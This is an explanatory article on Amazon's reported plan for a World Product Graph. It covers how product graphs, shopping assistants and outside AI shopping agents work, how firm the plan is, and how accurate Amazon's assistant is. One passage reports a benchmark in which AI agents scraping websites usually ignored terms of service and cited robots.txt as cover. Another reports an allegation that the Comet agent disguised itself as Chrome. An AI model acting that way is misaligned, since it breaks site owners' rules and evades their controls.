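# Amazon's World Product Graph and the contest over AI shopping agents

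## What are product graphs and AI shopping agents?

On November 13, 2026, Reuters reported that Amazon plans a database of virtually every product on sale anywhere, including goods that Amazon does not sell. Amazon would use this World Product Graph to keep shoppers from leaving for Google and other sites, and to counter AI agents that shop on a person's behalf. The story, which The Jerusalem Post ran as *Amazon plans to own international product data, battle AI shopping agents*, is based on a document that Amazon calls an outdated draft.

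### Products, listings and graphs

Product data is the set of facts that describe a product, such as its name, maker, size, ingredients, price and compatible products. Online shoppers mostly see it in listings. A listing is one seller's offer of one product on one site. A printer on sale in three shops is one product with three listings, which may differ in almost everything, from the wording of the title to the price.

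Some of these facts belong to the product and others to the listing. The printer has the same width in every shop, but its price and delivery date vary between shops. Google's *Type name*, a reference page on the fields that describe a product, defines the barcode number in an offer as the number of the product "to which the offer refers", so two listings with the same number should be offers of the same product. Many listings have no barcode number, so a person or a program has to judge from titles, specifications and pictures whether two listings describe the same product. This task is called product matching.

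A product graph is a database that stores products, their attributes and the relations between them as linked records. ("Graph" has its mathematical sense here: points, and lines that join them.) The basic unit is a triple, meaning two records and the link between them. *Billion-scale Pre-trained E-commerce Product Knowledge Graph Model* (2021) gives the example (iPhone, brandIs, Apple), and describes a retail platform's graph with more than 70 billion such triples. Seven are enough to show the idea. Take an imaginary Printer 100, its newer model Printer 200, two ink cartridges, and three shops with one listing each:

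| Record | Link | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Cartridge 40 | is a consumable for | Printer 100 |
| Cartridge 40XL | is a consumable for | Printer 100 |
| Cartridge 40XL | is a consumable for | Printer 200 |
| Printer 200 | is the successor of | Printer 100 |
| Listing 1 (Shop A, $18) | offers | Cartridge 40 |
| Listing 2 (Shop B, $16) | offers | Cartridge 40 |
| Listing 3 (Shop C, $24) | offers | Cartridge 40XL |

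The link names are similar to standard ones. Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for describing things on web pages, uses *isConsumableFor* to link a cartridge to its printers and *successorOf* to link a newer model to the one before it.

Suppose someone owns Printer 100, expects to replace it with the newer model next year, and wants to buy ink today that will work in both. A program can find that ink by following links. It starts at Printer 100 and follows the successor link to Printer 200. It then looks up the cartridges linked to each printer and finds that only Cartridge 40XL is linked to both. Finally, it follows the "offers" link to Listing 3, where Shop C sells the cartridge for $24.

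The three listings alone cannot answer the question. If the titles read "No. 40 black ink", "Genuine black cartridge 40" and "High-capacity ink 40XL", a search for "Printer 100" finds nothing, because no shop put the printer's name in the title. Sorting by price puts Shop B first, but its cartridge won't work in the new printer. The missing facts exist somewhere, probably on the maker's website, and a patient shopper or a capable AI model could look them up. The internal document that Reuters reviewed calls such facts "product relationships" and describes it as a problem that shoppers leave Amazon to research them.

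The table has no link between Cartridge 40 and Printer 200, which could mean either that the cartridge does not fit or that nobody recorded that it does. *Exploiting Knowledge Graphs for Facilitating Product/Service Discovery* (2020), which models a catalogue of computers, works under the open-world assumption, in which a missing fact counts as unknown rather than false. This avoids claiming more than the data shows, but a shopper who asks whether a cartridge fits wants a yes or a no. A graph can support a "no" only if somebody has entered it, or if the graph's owner has good reason to think the list of fitting cartridges is complete.

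Some existing graphs do not separate products from listings as the table does. The same 2020 catalogue attaches price and retailer directly to the product, which becomes awkward when several shops charge different prices. *AutoPKG* (Hongwimol, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes a graph built at Lazada, a Southeast Asian marketplace owned by Alibaba. Every marketplace listing in it gets its own "product" record, linked to a product type (such as ink cartridge) and attribute values (such as black), so the same cartridge from two sellers would appear as two products. This does little harm when filtering and searching within one store, but a database of everything on sale anywhere would need to separate products from listings to avoid thousands of duplicate records for the same printer.

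Retailers have a commercial reason to build product graphs. When Hongwimol and colleagues fed the attributes from their graph into Lazada's live site, the value of goods sold rose by 5.32% in search and 7.89% in recommendations, though the page filters showed no significant change. Those gains came from better descriptions of goods that Lazada already carried, so they are weaker evidence about a graph of goods that a store does not sell.

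Amazon has worked on its own product graph since at least 2018. In an article from about that time, Amazon gave the example of a shopper whose aunt has celiac disease, who could ask for gluten-free yogurts instead of checking labels brand by brand. Xin Luna Dong, then a principal scientist on the project, said that the graph would structure the world's information "as it relates to everything available on Amazon". The World Product Graph would not be limited to what is available on Amazon.

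### How Amazon earns from a visit

Amazon can make money from a single shopping visit in several ways. When the shopper buys something from Amazon's own stock, Amazon keeps the difference between what it paid and what the shopper pays. Outside sellers supply many of the goods on the site, and Amazon charges them fees, typically a share of the price and often storage and delivery charges. Brands and sellers also pay Amazon for advertising. PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* describes the sponsored listings, display adverts and videos that shoppers see while they browse.

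Amazon's sales income and seller fees depend on a purchase. Its advertising income depends on a person looking at a screen, even if that person buys nothing. Advertisers pay Amazon to reach humans, according to a court complaint quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. If software does the browsing, Amazon can earn its full margin or fee on the order while earning nothing from the adverts along the way.

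The visit also leaves a record of what the shopper searched for, compared and rejected. EMARKETER, a market research firm, considers this data a major selling point of Amazon's advertising business and thinks purchases through agents could limit Amazon's access to it.

### One purchase by two routes

A shopping assistant is a chatbot that a retailer runs to answer questions about products on its own site. Amazon's is Alexa for Shopping. PPC Land's *Amazon merges Rufus and Alexa into one shopping assistant* (2026) reported that it was called Rufus until May 13, 2026, when Amazon merged Rufus with the personalization features of its voice assistant, Alexa+. An AI shopping agent is software that searches for products, and sometimes buys them, on a person's behalf across websites. To a retailer, an agent run by another company is an outside agent. The owner of Printer 100 could buy ink through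 a shopping assistant or an outside agent.

With Alexa for Shopping, the shopper types the question into Amazon's search bar. People had to click an icon to open Rufus, but Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026) reported that the new assistant's answers would appear in the search bar by default. The assistant draws on Amazon's catalogue, customer reviews, questions and answers from other shoppers, and material from the wider web. It also uses Amazon's data about the customer, which may well include the order for the printer. It then suggests a cartridge and puts it in the cart for the shopper to review and pay for. Members of Prime, Amazon's subscription program, can also set a target price at which the assistant buys the item automatically, using their default payment method and address.

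On this route, Amazon sees the shopper's question, the alternatives they turned down, and the order, and it takes the payment. It also shows the shopper adverts, some of them now inside the conversation. *Amazon Retires Rufus and Launches Alexa for Shopping* (2026), from the trade blog EcomCrew, reported that Amazon began to charge for "Sponsored Prompts", paid placements in the assistant's answers, on March 25, 2026. Whoever runs the assistant also has a large say in which products it names. EcomCrew cited research by the firm Workflow Labs in which Rufus cut a page of about 50 results down to roughly five named products.

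Suppose instead that the shopper uses Comet, a web browser with a built-in AI agent from the AI search company Perplexity. The shopper logs in to Amazon and tells the agent to buy ink that fits both printers. The agent searches, opens a few pages, picks a cartridge and checks out, as a person would. The technology blog Educated Guesswork points out that browser agents use the same links, buttons and form fields as their users, so they need no special support from a site and work whether or not its owner wants them there.

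Amazon still takes the payment, because the order goes through the shopper's own account, but it learns much less about the shopper. Perplexity receives the request in the shopper's own words, while Amazon receives some page views and an order. Amazon may not be able to tell that software produced them. Its complaint alleges that Comet identified itself to the site exactly as Google's Chrome browser does. No human looks at the adverts, and the complaint describes the work of detecting views by agents and removing them before Amazon bills its advertisers.

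The two companies disagree about whether Comet makes shoppers better off. Amazon argues in its complaint that Comet may miss the best price or delivery method, or may not offer to add the item to a delivery already on its way. Perplexity replies that easier shopping means more transactions, and that Amazon cares more about showing adverts than about convenience. Neither company is neutral, and the answer probably varies with the purchase.

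Amazon can also lose the order entirely on this route. An agent that works across websites can check Shops A, B and C before it opens Amazon, and if Shop C has the right cartridge for less, the shopper buys it there. Amazon may never learn that anyone was looking. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, describes Amazon's September 2026 block on Meta's Muse, a newer outside agent, as part of a wider industry fight over who will control the customer relationship when agents do the buying.

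Amazon has built both a shopping assistant and an agent. For some branded products that Amazon's own store doesn't sell, the assistant shows a "Buy for Me" button. If the customer chooses it, Amazon's software buys the item from another merchant on the customer's behalf, which makes it an outside agent to that merchant. A "Shop Direct" button instead sends the customer to the merchant's site.

### Crawling, product feeds and robots.txt

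Crawling means using software to visit web pages automatically and copy their contents. A crawler starts from a set of known addresses, fetches each page and follows its links to find more. Search engines find most of what they index this way. A crawler that collects product data must also extract names, prices and specifications from pages that every shop lays out differently, and it must return often because shops change their prices. Some automated visits instead fetch a single page when a user asks a question. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark of how ready online shops are for AI agents, cites network data in which this user-triggered crawling grew more than fifteenfold during 2025.

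A product feed is a structured file or data stream in which a brand or retailer supplies its product data to another company. The maker of Cartridge 40XL might send a row with the cartridge's barcode number, name, page yield and compatible printers, and send it again whenever something changes. The recipient doesn't have to infer these facts from web pages, and it gets facts that the maker may never have published. But a feed covers only the companies that agree to send one, and they choose what goes in it. Under Amazon's plan, some brands and retailers contribute data continuously, and Amazon crawls other retailers' sites for the rest.

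A website can ask crawlers to stay away through robots.txt, a file in which it sets out which automated visitors may open which pages. Martijn Koster devised the format in 1994, and the current standard is Koster, Illyes and colleagues, in *RFC 9309*. A shop's file might contain these lines:

```
User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /ink/
Allow: /ink/printer-100/
```

Under these rules, the crawler ExampleBot should stay out of the shop's ink pages, except those for Printer 100, because the longer and more specific rule takes precedence. Other crawlers may open every page because no rule applies to them. Compliance is voluntary, since the standard describes rules that crawlers "are requested to honor" and adds that they "are not a form of access authorization". The rules also work only on software that gives its own name, so a browser agent that identifies itself as Chrome matches no rule about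 agents. Amazon still relies on robots.txt. In November 2025 Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) reported that Amazon had added a rule against ChatGPT-User, the software that fetches live pages for users of OpenAI's chatbot. Amazon had already blocked the crawler that gathers OpenAI's training data.

An agent that reads robots.txt may still break a site's rules, partly because the terms of service can forbid what robots.txt allows. *ScrapeBench* (2026) tested whether AI agents follow such rules when a user asks them to copy data from websites. In one case, an agent based on GPT, OpenAI's family of models, fetched robots.txt every time and the terms of service 82.8% of the time, but complied in only 14.2% of trials. When agents stated a reason for copying from sites that explicitly prohibited it, 69.7% of the time they cited permission in robots.txt and disregarded the terms.

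## What did Reuters report, and how firm is the plan?

Nearly everything publicly known about the World Product Graph comes from one Reuters story. Reuters reviewed an internal Amazon document, spoke to people familiar with the matter and asked Amazon for comment. The Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted the story as *Amazon’s plan to own the world’s product data* (2026), and The Jerusalem Post ran it under a different headline. Many more outlets summarized it, but all these versions count as one piece of evidence.

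### What each claim rests on

Reuters had better support for some parts of the story than for others.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Amazon wants data on virtually every item on sale, whether or not it stocks the item | The document and unnamed people |
| Shoppers leave Amazon to research how products relate to each other | The document, in a direct quotation |
| Some brands and retailers would send data continuously, and Amazon would crawl other retailers' sites | The document |
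| Coca-Cola and Bayer have signed up to contribute data, and Amazon held a summit with Procter & Gamble about a trial | The document; the companies did not respond to Reuters |
| The project belongs to Amazon's Selection & Catalog Systems unit | The document |
| The release date is October 1, 2027 | The document |
| Amazon's own assistant often gives inaccurate answers | The document; Amazon disputes the figures |
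| Amazon is moving staff to the project | One unnamed person |
| Amazon could still change or drop the project | Unnamed people |
| The database would protect Amazon against outside agents | Unnamed people |
| The database could cut into Google's dominance of online search and hold off Walmart | Reuters' own inference |

The scope is the best-supported claim, since the people's accounts of it match the document, but the wording is Reuters' own. Reuters was paraphrasing when it wrote "virtually every item for sale on Earth" and when it opened the story with a secret plan to "own the world's product information". "Own" suggests exclusive control, but the product feeds and crawling described in the document would give Amazon a copy of facts that brands and shops also keep. "Virtually every item" also leaves unclear whether the database would include, for example, second-hand goods or things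 on sale only in a village shop.

The claim about defending against outside agents has a weaker basis than its place in the headline suggests. In the sentences Reuters quoted from the document, Amazon's competitors for shoppers' attention are Google, brand websites, review sites and tech forums. Two summaries attribute the claim about agents to Reuters' unnamed sources: 东方财富网's *亚马逊被曝酝酿“世界商品图谱”计划 拟收录全球几乎所有在售商品数据* (2026), from a Chinese financial site, and ПРАЙМ's *Секретный план* (2026), from a Russian news agency. The document may make the same argument in passages Reuters did not quote.

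According to 东方财富网, the sources also described Amazon executives as increasingly wary of agents, which could lead users to sites with fuller product data. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had played down agents on the third-quarter earnings call, saying that few customers yet buy much through them. The two accounts are compatible, because a company can prepare for a threat that is still small. But the claim that Amazon's motive is defensive comes from unnamed sources, and Amazon has not confirmed it.

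Selection & Catalog Systems is a plausible unit for such a project, since a world database would extend the catalogue Amazon already keeps. Reuters reported that the project is being organized under Robert Tekiela, a vice president in the unit, who did not respond to a request for comment. In the sentence that names him, Reuters cites the document as its source for the unit but gives no separate source for his role.

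### How a PR/FAQ works

The document is a PR/FAQ, short for "press release and frequently asked questions". Reuters describes the format as typically a six-page narrative memo that gives the rationale and business case for a new product or service. Amazon calls the method behind it "working backwards". A team starts from the announcement it would like to make on launch day, then works out what it would have to build to make it true.

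The memo opens with a press release that gives an imagined launch date, states a problem that customers have, and describes the product as if people could already use it. Questions and answers follow. Some questions are ones a customer or journalist might ask. Others are from colleagues' point of view and cover what the product would cost, what technology it needs and how it might fail. Managers challenge the memo, and the team rewrites it. The managers may eventually fund the idea or lose interest.

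Writing as if the product existed makes the team say early, in plain words, what a customer would gain. An engineering proposal can describe a database for pages without mentioning its users, but that is harder to do in a press release. In the printer example, the release might announce that owners of Printer 100 can now find ink that also fits Printer 200 without leaving Amazon. An employee could write that sentence before anyone had recorded any cartridges. The format appeals to Amazon because a team can drop a bad idea after some writing instead of a year of engineering.

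Reuters reported that not all of these memos become products but gave no success rate, so outsiders cannot estimate from the existence of a PR/FAQ how likely Amazon is to launch what it describes. Even a known rate would need care, because the term covers both a first draft that one manager wrote in a week and a late draft that senior executives have approved. Amazon called this one a draft, which suggests that it had not reached the end of the process when somebody saved the copy that Reuters saw.

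### What the document proves

The document shows that somebody at Amazon worked out the idea in some detail, with a unit, a way of collecting data and a list of partners. There is little doubt that it is authentic, since Amazon treated it as a real internal document in its statement. It does not show that Amazon has approved or paid for the project, and a PR/FAQ can describe a finished service even if none of it exists.

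The format also makes it hard for an outsider to tell which statements are about the present, because a писатель of a press release for October 2027 writes as if that date had arrived. One of the quoted sentences seems to do this. It says of answers about products that "the only way to find them has been to leave Amazon". "Has been" makes sense if the new service has just solved the problem, which shoppers in 2026 still have.

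The same doubt applies to the partners. If the line about Coca-Cola and Bayer comes from the press release, it could be something the author hoped to announce by launch day. If it comes from the questions and answers, it more likely records a deal that Amazon had already made. Reuters, which saw the document, wrote that Amazon had "already" signed the companies up. A "CEO-level P&G/Amazon summit" about a trial would also be an odd thing to invent for a launch announcement. The deals are therefore probably real, or at least somebody at Amazon believed they were, but nobody outside Amazon has confirmed them.

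The release date is less certain than the partners. A press release needs a date, so the author had to choose one, and Reuters calls this one aspirational. It is also only the date of an announcement, so Amazon could announce the service with good data on printers and yogurt and very little on anything else, then add the rest over several years.

### Amazon's reply and the staffing claim

Amazon told Reuters that outdated drafts often give an incomplete picture, and that a brainstorming document like this one "doesn't necessarily reflect our current plans". It added that it is always working to make its catalogue comprehensive, accurate and helpful.

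This falls short of a denial. Amazon did not say that it had dropped the project or that the project never existed, and the word "necessarily" leaves room for the document to match current plans quite closely. According to ПРАЙМ, Amazon also said that the document's data on the quality of its assistant was well out of date and that accuracy is about 97%. Amazon therefore corrected a detail that made a current product look bad, but commented only in general terms on the plan itself. I would not read much into this difference, because companies rarely discuss unannounced products, and Amazon would have the same reason to be vague whether the project was going well or had been dropped.

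The draft's age would help show how far to rely on the description "outdated." When Reuters published, the planned release date was still more than ten months away. ПРАЙМ calls the assistant Rufus, a name Amazon dropped in May 2026. If that name comes from the document, the draft was probably at least about six months old, but journalists may have kept using the familiar name.

One of the people who spoke to Reuters said that Amazon was reassigning staff to start the project. Companies seldom reassign employees to an idea they have abandoned, so if this person is right, Amazon was still pursuing the plan in autumn 2026, however old the draft is. But the claim comes from a single unnamed source, without a headcount, so the staff could be a dozen engineers building a prototype or a department of several hundred. Reuters' sources also said that Amazon could change or cancel the project because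 of financial or other concerns.

Amazon's statement and the staffing claim can both be true. The draft may be an old version of a plan that Amazon is still pursuing in some form. If so, the general aim is more certain than the date, the partners or the method.

Earlier evidence supports this reading. The abstract of a 2017 Amazon workshop talk, *Challenges and Innovations in Building a Product Knowledge Graph*, described work on a graph "for all products in the world". Shopifreaks' *Amazon’s secret Starfish project aims to become the world’s product source* (2025) summarized a Business Insider report on other internal documents that described much the same goal. Reuters' document is therefore not the only evidence of the ambition. Amazon has had this goal for at least nine years and was still drafting plans for it in the 2020s, which is a reason for caution about any launch date.

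### What Reuters could not determine

Reuters stated several gaps in its own reporting. It could not determine:

- whether Amazon will carry out the plan, or when
- whether October 1, 2027 is a realistic deadline for making the plan public
- how Amazon would crawl other retailers' sites
- whether Amazon would need to seek permission in all cases

The missing details about crawling affect the plan's scope as well as its method. Suppose Shop C sells Cartridge 40XL but sends Amazon no feed and blocks its crawler. Amazon might still learn from the maker that the cartridge exists and which printers it fits, but it would need another source for Shop C's price and stock. If many shops did the same, Amazon could end up with a broad database of products but patchy data on shops' listings. The claim about "virtually every item" could still be true, but the service would be much less useful to someone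 looking for the cheapest ink.

### How later coverage changed the story

Some summaries are firmer than the Reuters original. ПРАЙМ gives October 1, 2027 as the planned launch date and omits the word "aspirational". It also cites Reuters for the claim that Coca-Cola and Bayer have already joined the project, although Reuters attributed that claim to the document.

*Таємний план Amazon* (2026), an article on a Ukrainian technology site, is another step removed, since it cites a Ukrainian outlet that cites Reuters. It says "sources" confirmed the staff changes, while Reuters had one person. It also says Amazon is already testing its cooperation with Procter & Gamble, but Reuters reported a summit for a trial and did not say that the trial had begun. A reader could easily conclude that brands are filling the database now, which Reuters did not report.

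The headline of *Amazon is reportedly working on a database* (Chen, 2026) is a milder case. "Working on" is fair if the staffing claim is true, but it makes one unnamed person's claim the main news. The headline also puts "virtually every item for sale on Earth" in quotation marks, so readers could mistake Reuters' paraphrase for Amazon's own words.

Other outlets kept closer to the evidence. Slashdot's *Amazon's Plan to Index the World's Online Shopping Data* (2026) describes Amazon as "considering" the database and prints the company's statement in full. 东方财富网 says the plan is at the concept stage and that nobody knows whether it will go ahead.

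Neither Amazon nor Reuters appears to have added anything substantial since November 13. On November 23, *Amazon's World Product Graph* (Ofonagoro, 2026) still called the plan a proposal and relied on the original Reuters story and Amazon's reply.

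## Why does Amazon want data on products it does not sell?

The internal document gives two reasons for the World Product Graph. Shoppers leave Amazon to research products, and Amazon's assistant gives wrong or incomplete answers. Both problems come partly from missing facts, some of them about products Amazon does not sell.

Suppose Amazon stocks Cartridge 40XL, which fits Printer 200, but only the maker sells the printer. The link "is a consumable for" needs a record for both products, and a catalogue of Amazon's own goods has none for the printer. The printer's owner looks up the right ink on the maker's website, which may well sell it too, and Amazon loses the ink order because it has no data on the printer.

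The same difficulty arises when a shopper compares two vacuum cleaners and only one is on Amazon, because the shopper has to read about the other elsewhere. Ofonagoro suggests that Amazon may want to help people choose even if they buy from another shop, because outside agents are forcing it to compete for influence over what shoppers discover. Amazon would lose the sale but keep the data and advertising income from the visit.

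### Where shoppers start

Reuters illustrated the first problem with figures from a 2025 research report by the investment bank Morgan Stanley, which The Jerusalem Post reprinted:

| Starting point | When researching products | When they know exactly what to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 57% | 23% |
| Amazon | 16% | 41% |
| Walmart | not given | 18% |

Reuters doesn't give the sample size, country or question wording. It also describes the first column as shares of online shoppers and the second as shares of searches, so the two may measure different things. Sampling error is unlikely to explain a 41-point gap between Google and Amazon, but question wording can easily change which company comes first.

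A survey that simply asks people where they start when they shop online could put either Amazon or Google ahead without any change in how people shop. The result depends on how many respondents think of a time when they knew what they wanted, and how many think of a time when they had to do research. Let *k* be the share who think of a time when they knew what they wanted. If Morgan Stanley's percentages hold for both groups, 16 + 25*k* percent of people will name Amazon and 57 − 34*k* percent will name Google. The two are level when *k* is about 0.69, and Amazon leads by 36% to 30% when *k* is 0.8.

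So a survey can put Amazon first without contradicting Morgan Stanley, because the result depends on the question and on who answers it. People restock ink and shampoo far more often than they choose a printer, so a question about someone's last online purchase would probably favour Amazon. A question about where people look for information would favour Google. Some surveys let people tick several sites, so both companies can score above 50%. A sample of Amazon customers will also name Amazon more often than a sample of all adults.

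The Morgan Stanley figures also measure something slightly different from the problem in the document, which is that customers leave Amazon to do "painstaking research". A shopper who begins at Google was not on Amazon in the first place. Better data would immediately help customers who are already on Amazon, but those who start at Google would have to learn that Amazon can answer research questions and then change their habit. The 57% also doesn't measure lost sales, because a shopper can start at Google and still buy from Amazon.

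### How a shopping assistant composes an answer

*Alexa pour vos Achats promet le meilleur prix* (2026), from Le Recul, a French site that checks the promises of AI products, quotes the document on the second problem. According to its translation, many of Rufus's answers are false or incomplete, but customers lack the expertise to detect the errors.

Shopping assistants generally look up relevant text first and then have a language model write an answer from it. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. For the question "Which ink works in both Printer 100 and Printer 200?", the steps would be roughly these:

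1. A model reads the question and turns it into a search for ink that fits two named printers.
2. Search software fetches matching product records, along with reviews, customer questions and perhaps some web pages.
3. The software places this material in a language model's input, next to the shopper's question.
4. The model writes a reply, and the site adds products that the shopper can buy.

Amazon says its assistant uses a router to choose among several language models as requests come in, and draws on a graph of product attributes and customer preferences.

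A missing attribute can exclude a product as early as the second step. According to PPC Land, which relies on outside research, an Amazon system called COSMO matches products to a shopper's intent by reading structured fields behind the product page instead of the text that shoppers see. If those fields classify a windbreaker as suitable for hiking, COSMO can offer it to someone who asks for a hiking jacket, even if the listing never uses those words. If the seller left the field empty, the windbreaker can drop out before the language model has read anything about it. The reply may then be accurate but incomplete, and the shopper cannot see what is missing.

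Other errors arise when the model writes the reply. Suppose the record for Cartridge 40 lists Printer 100 but has no entry for Printer 200, and one reviewer wrote that the ink "works great in my new printer". The model could reply that it's unclear whether the cartridge fits Printer 200. It could also say the cartridge doesn't fit because Printer 200 isn't listed, or rely on the review and recommend a cartridge that does not fit. If the record itself wrongly lists Printer 200, a model that reproduces the record accurately will repeat the mistake, and all these replies can sound equally confident.

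Sometimes the catalogue has no place for the fact. In *Rufus Giving False Information / Raising "Features" Not Part of Product Details*, a post on Amazon's seller forum, the merchant Seller_Ggt6s7zXEwLbA complained that Rufus was raising the question of whether a refrigerator magnet leaves residue. According to the merchant, sellers cannot supply the answer because Amazon's product forms have no field for it. This is one complaint from someone with goods to sell, but the difficulty is plausible because shoppers can ask about far more than any form covers.

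Amazon partly relies on shoppers to report mistakes. When another merchant, Seller_vgDzlIXXsMqfr, complained that Rufus was giving shoppers false information about a product, an Amazon moderator admitted that the technology "won't always get it exactly right" and pointed to the thumbs-down button. Shoppers can only report errors they notice, and someone who asks which ink fits a printer usually doesn't know enough to recognize a wrong answer until the cartridge arrives. If the document is right about customers' expertise, their feedback will miss many of the errors that matter most.

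### Why complete data could make answers cheaper

According to *Таємний план Amazon*, the leaked document also describes the assistant as requiring a lot of computing power. Slashdot adds that the database could let Amazon use cheaper models. Neither explains how, but the likely reason is that the cost of an answer depends mostly on the model's size and how much text it reads and writes.

Invented numbers for the ink question illustrate the difference in cost. Without a record of which cartridges fit, the assistant might fetch four web pages of 3,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). Reading all 12,000 tokens, working out which printer each statement is about, and resolving any contradictions requires a capable model. With a complete product graph, ordinary software follows the links to the cartridge, and a small model turns perhaps 200 tokens of records into a sentence.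 The small model reads one-sixtieth of the text, and if it also costs a fifth as much per token, the cost of reading falls by a factor of 300.

Amazon could also reuse answers. Once somebody has established that Cartridge 40XL fits both printers, Amazon can tell later customers without having a model work it out again. A question like "What should I buy my father, who has taken up fishing?" would still need a stronger model, because no record contains the answer. Amazon's router could send such questions to a larger model and easy ones to a small one.

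The saving depends on how much people use the assistant. *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's count of more than 400 million users in a year. If each of them asked ten questions a year, saving one cent per answer would save $40 million. That is modest for a company of Amazon's size, and Amazon would have to subtract the cost of collecting the data and keeping it fresh. Heavier use would raise the figure, but on assumptions like these, cheaper answers are a welcome side effect of cataloguing the world's products rather than a strong reason to do it.

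### What outside tests found

Several outsiders examined Amazon's assistant in 2026, mostly for things other than factual accuracy. On November 9, the analytics company SmartScout asked it about eight product categories. Le Recul reports that the assistant named 13 of the 24 best-selling brands, as many as ChatGPT and more than Google's Gemini. The test measures how closely the suggestions match sales rankings, so it would not credit a little-known brand that was a better answer or catch a wrong specification for a famous one. The tie with ChatGPT, a general chatbot, is still awkward for Amazon, because Amazon's assistant can draw on the company's catalogue.

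At the assistant's French launch on November 13, Amazon promised to help people find the right products at the best price. Le Recul tested that promise on November 28, the day after Black Friday, by checking the prices of five products on Amazon and at other shops. It did not use the assistant on an account. Two products were cheaper elsewhere, two cost the same, and one was clearly cheaper on Amazon. Amazon had charged less for four of the five at some point in the previous twelve months. Five products are too few to compare Amazon's prices with other shops' in general, but they show that some products are cheaper elsewhere. According to Le Recul, the French assistant covers only Amazon's offers, so it cannot tell shoppers when another shop is cheaper. Data on other shops' listings could change that if Amazon chose to show it, but more accurate data on Amazon's own listings would not.

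Tom's Guide's *Shopping on Amazon or Walmart?* reported in July 2026 that, according to researchers, Amazon's and Walmart's shopping assistants hide American-made products. In August, News 12 Westchester's *Columbia report questions how Amazon, Walmart AI shopping tools handle* (2026) described a Columbia report on "Made in USA" claims, in which the assistants gave conflicting country-of-origin information for some products. Amazon disputes the report's conclusions. Country of origin is hard to get right, so a poor result on it is weak evidence of how an assistant handles screen sizes or ingredients.

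The largest test with published numbers did not include Amazon's assistant. The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026) reports a study by Product.ai, a startup that checks product claims against evidence and so has an interest in finding errors. Product.ai asked paid and free versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity 220 questions about products from laptops to sunscreen, asking each question five times per service. For 86% of the questions, it found a factual conflict that recurred when it repeated the question.

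That does not mean that 86% of the answers were wrong. A disagreement over one detail may be enough to mark a whole question as conflicting, and two services can quote different prices and both be right, because shops charge different prices. But the repetition rules out the simplest explanation, a one-time random error by a model. General chatbots evidently disagree a great deal about products, and Amazon's assistant probably has some of the same trouble, because it also uses general language models and material from the web.

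Older tests fit the idea that data is only part of the problem. In 2024, Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon's Shopping AI Is Confident and Wrong* found that Rufus's product suggestions were often wrong. In a separate article that year, Marketplace Pulse judged Rufus great at answering questions about a single product but unable to help people sort through the whole catalogue. Amazon already had the data on those products, but Rufus failed at choosing among them, and adding records of more products would have made the choice harder. Amazon has since rebuilt much of the system, so these findings don't show how Alexa for Shopping performs now.

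### What the 97% figure measures

Summaries of Amazon's statement to Reuters agree on the 97% figure but disagree about what Amazon called outdated. ПРАЙМ reports that Amazon called the document's data on quality well out of date. Le Recul reports that Amazon called the *usage* figures largely outdated and said separately that its own data showed accuracy of about 97% worldwide. If Le Recul is right, Amazon offered a better accuracy figure without saying that the criticism of Rufus's answers had ever been wrong or had since become outdated.

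Neither summary explains what counts as an accurate answer, who judged the answers, or which questions Amazon included. Each of these could change the number substantially.

For example, the effect of a 97% accuracy rate depends on whether it counts answers or individual statements. Assuming errors are independent, if 97% of answers are right, about 14% of conversations with five questions would contain at least one error (1 − 0.97⁵). If 97% of statements are right and a typical answer makes ten of them, about 26% of single answers would contain at least one error.

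Errors are probably not independent, either. Someone who asks five questions about a badly described printer may get several wrong answers, while someone who asks about a well-described phone gets none. With an error rate of 3% per answer, the share of five-question conversations with at least one error can be anywhere from 3%, if every answer in the affected conversations is wrong, to 15%, if no conversation has more than one error. The 14% figure is close to the top of that range. If errors cluster, the share would be lower, but the affected shoppers would get several wrong answers.

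An average can also hide errors on the questions that the World Product Graph is meant to help answer. In a hypothetical example, 90% of questions are easy, such as how wide a printer is, and the assistant gets 99% of them right. The other 10% are about which products work together, and it gets 79% of those right. Its overall accuracy is 97%, but it is wrong about one time in five when a shopper asks whether products work together.

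For these reasons, Amazon's figure and the document's criticism could both be true. Amazon has claimed that its assistant helped customers "billions of times", and a 3% error rate would mean 30 million mistakes in every billion answers. Until Amazon publishes its method, the 97% shows little more than that Amazon measures accuracy and is satisfied with the result.

### Which errors more data would fix

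Wrong answers have different causes, and a larger database helps with only some of them.

| Cause | Example | Would more data help? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | Nobody recorded that Cartridge 40XL fits Printer 200 | Yes, if a reliable source supplies it |
| No field for the fact | A shopper asks whether a magnet leaves residue | Only if Amazon adds a field and somebody fills it in |
| Wrong source data | The maker's own file lists the wrong printer | Only if a second source exposes the mistake |
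| Conflicting sources | Two sites give different countries of origin | Not without a rule for choosing between them |
| Wrong record | The software fetches a printer with a similar name | Rarely, and more records mean more similar names |
| Model error | The model has the right records and still picks Cartridge 40 | No |

The first row is the strongest argument for the plan, because an assistant with a record of which products work together doesn't have to guess. The document's emphasis on "product relationships" suggests its author had this kind of missing information in mind.

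Conflicting sources would become more common as the database grew. For the same blender, one shop may list the country of assembly and another the country where the brand has its head office. An assistant with one source would give a single answer, perhaps the wrong one, while an assistant with ten has to choose among them or tell the shopper that they disagree. More data makes the disagreement visible, but that is an improvement only if the assistant reports it.

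The two benefits that Slashdot mentions, fewer wrong answers and cheaper models, are also somewhat in tension. Smaller, cheaper models tend to make more mistakes when a question has several conditions, such as ink that fits two printers, costs under $25 and arrives by Friday. Amazon could avoid many of these mistakes by having ordinary software apply the conditions and using the model only to write the answer. If it gave the whole task to a weaker model to save money, it could remove one kind of error and add another.

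Most of these errors can happen with goods that Amazon already sells. If accuracy were the only aim, Amazon could start by filling the gaps in its own catalogue, which would be far cheaper than recording every product on sale anywhere. It needs data on other products to answer questions that involve them, such as whether its ink fits a printer it has never stocked, or whether a vacuum cleaner it doesn't carry is better than one it does.

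## How could a database of every product be built?

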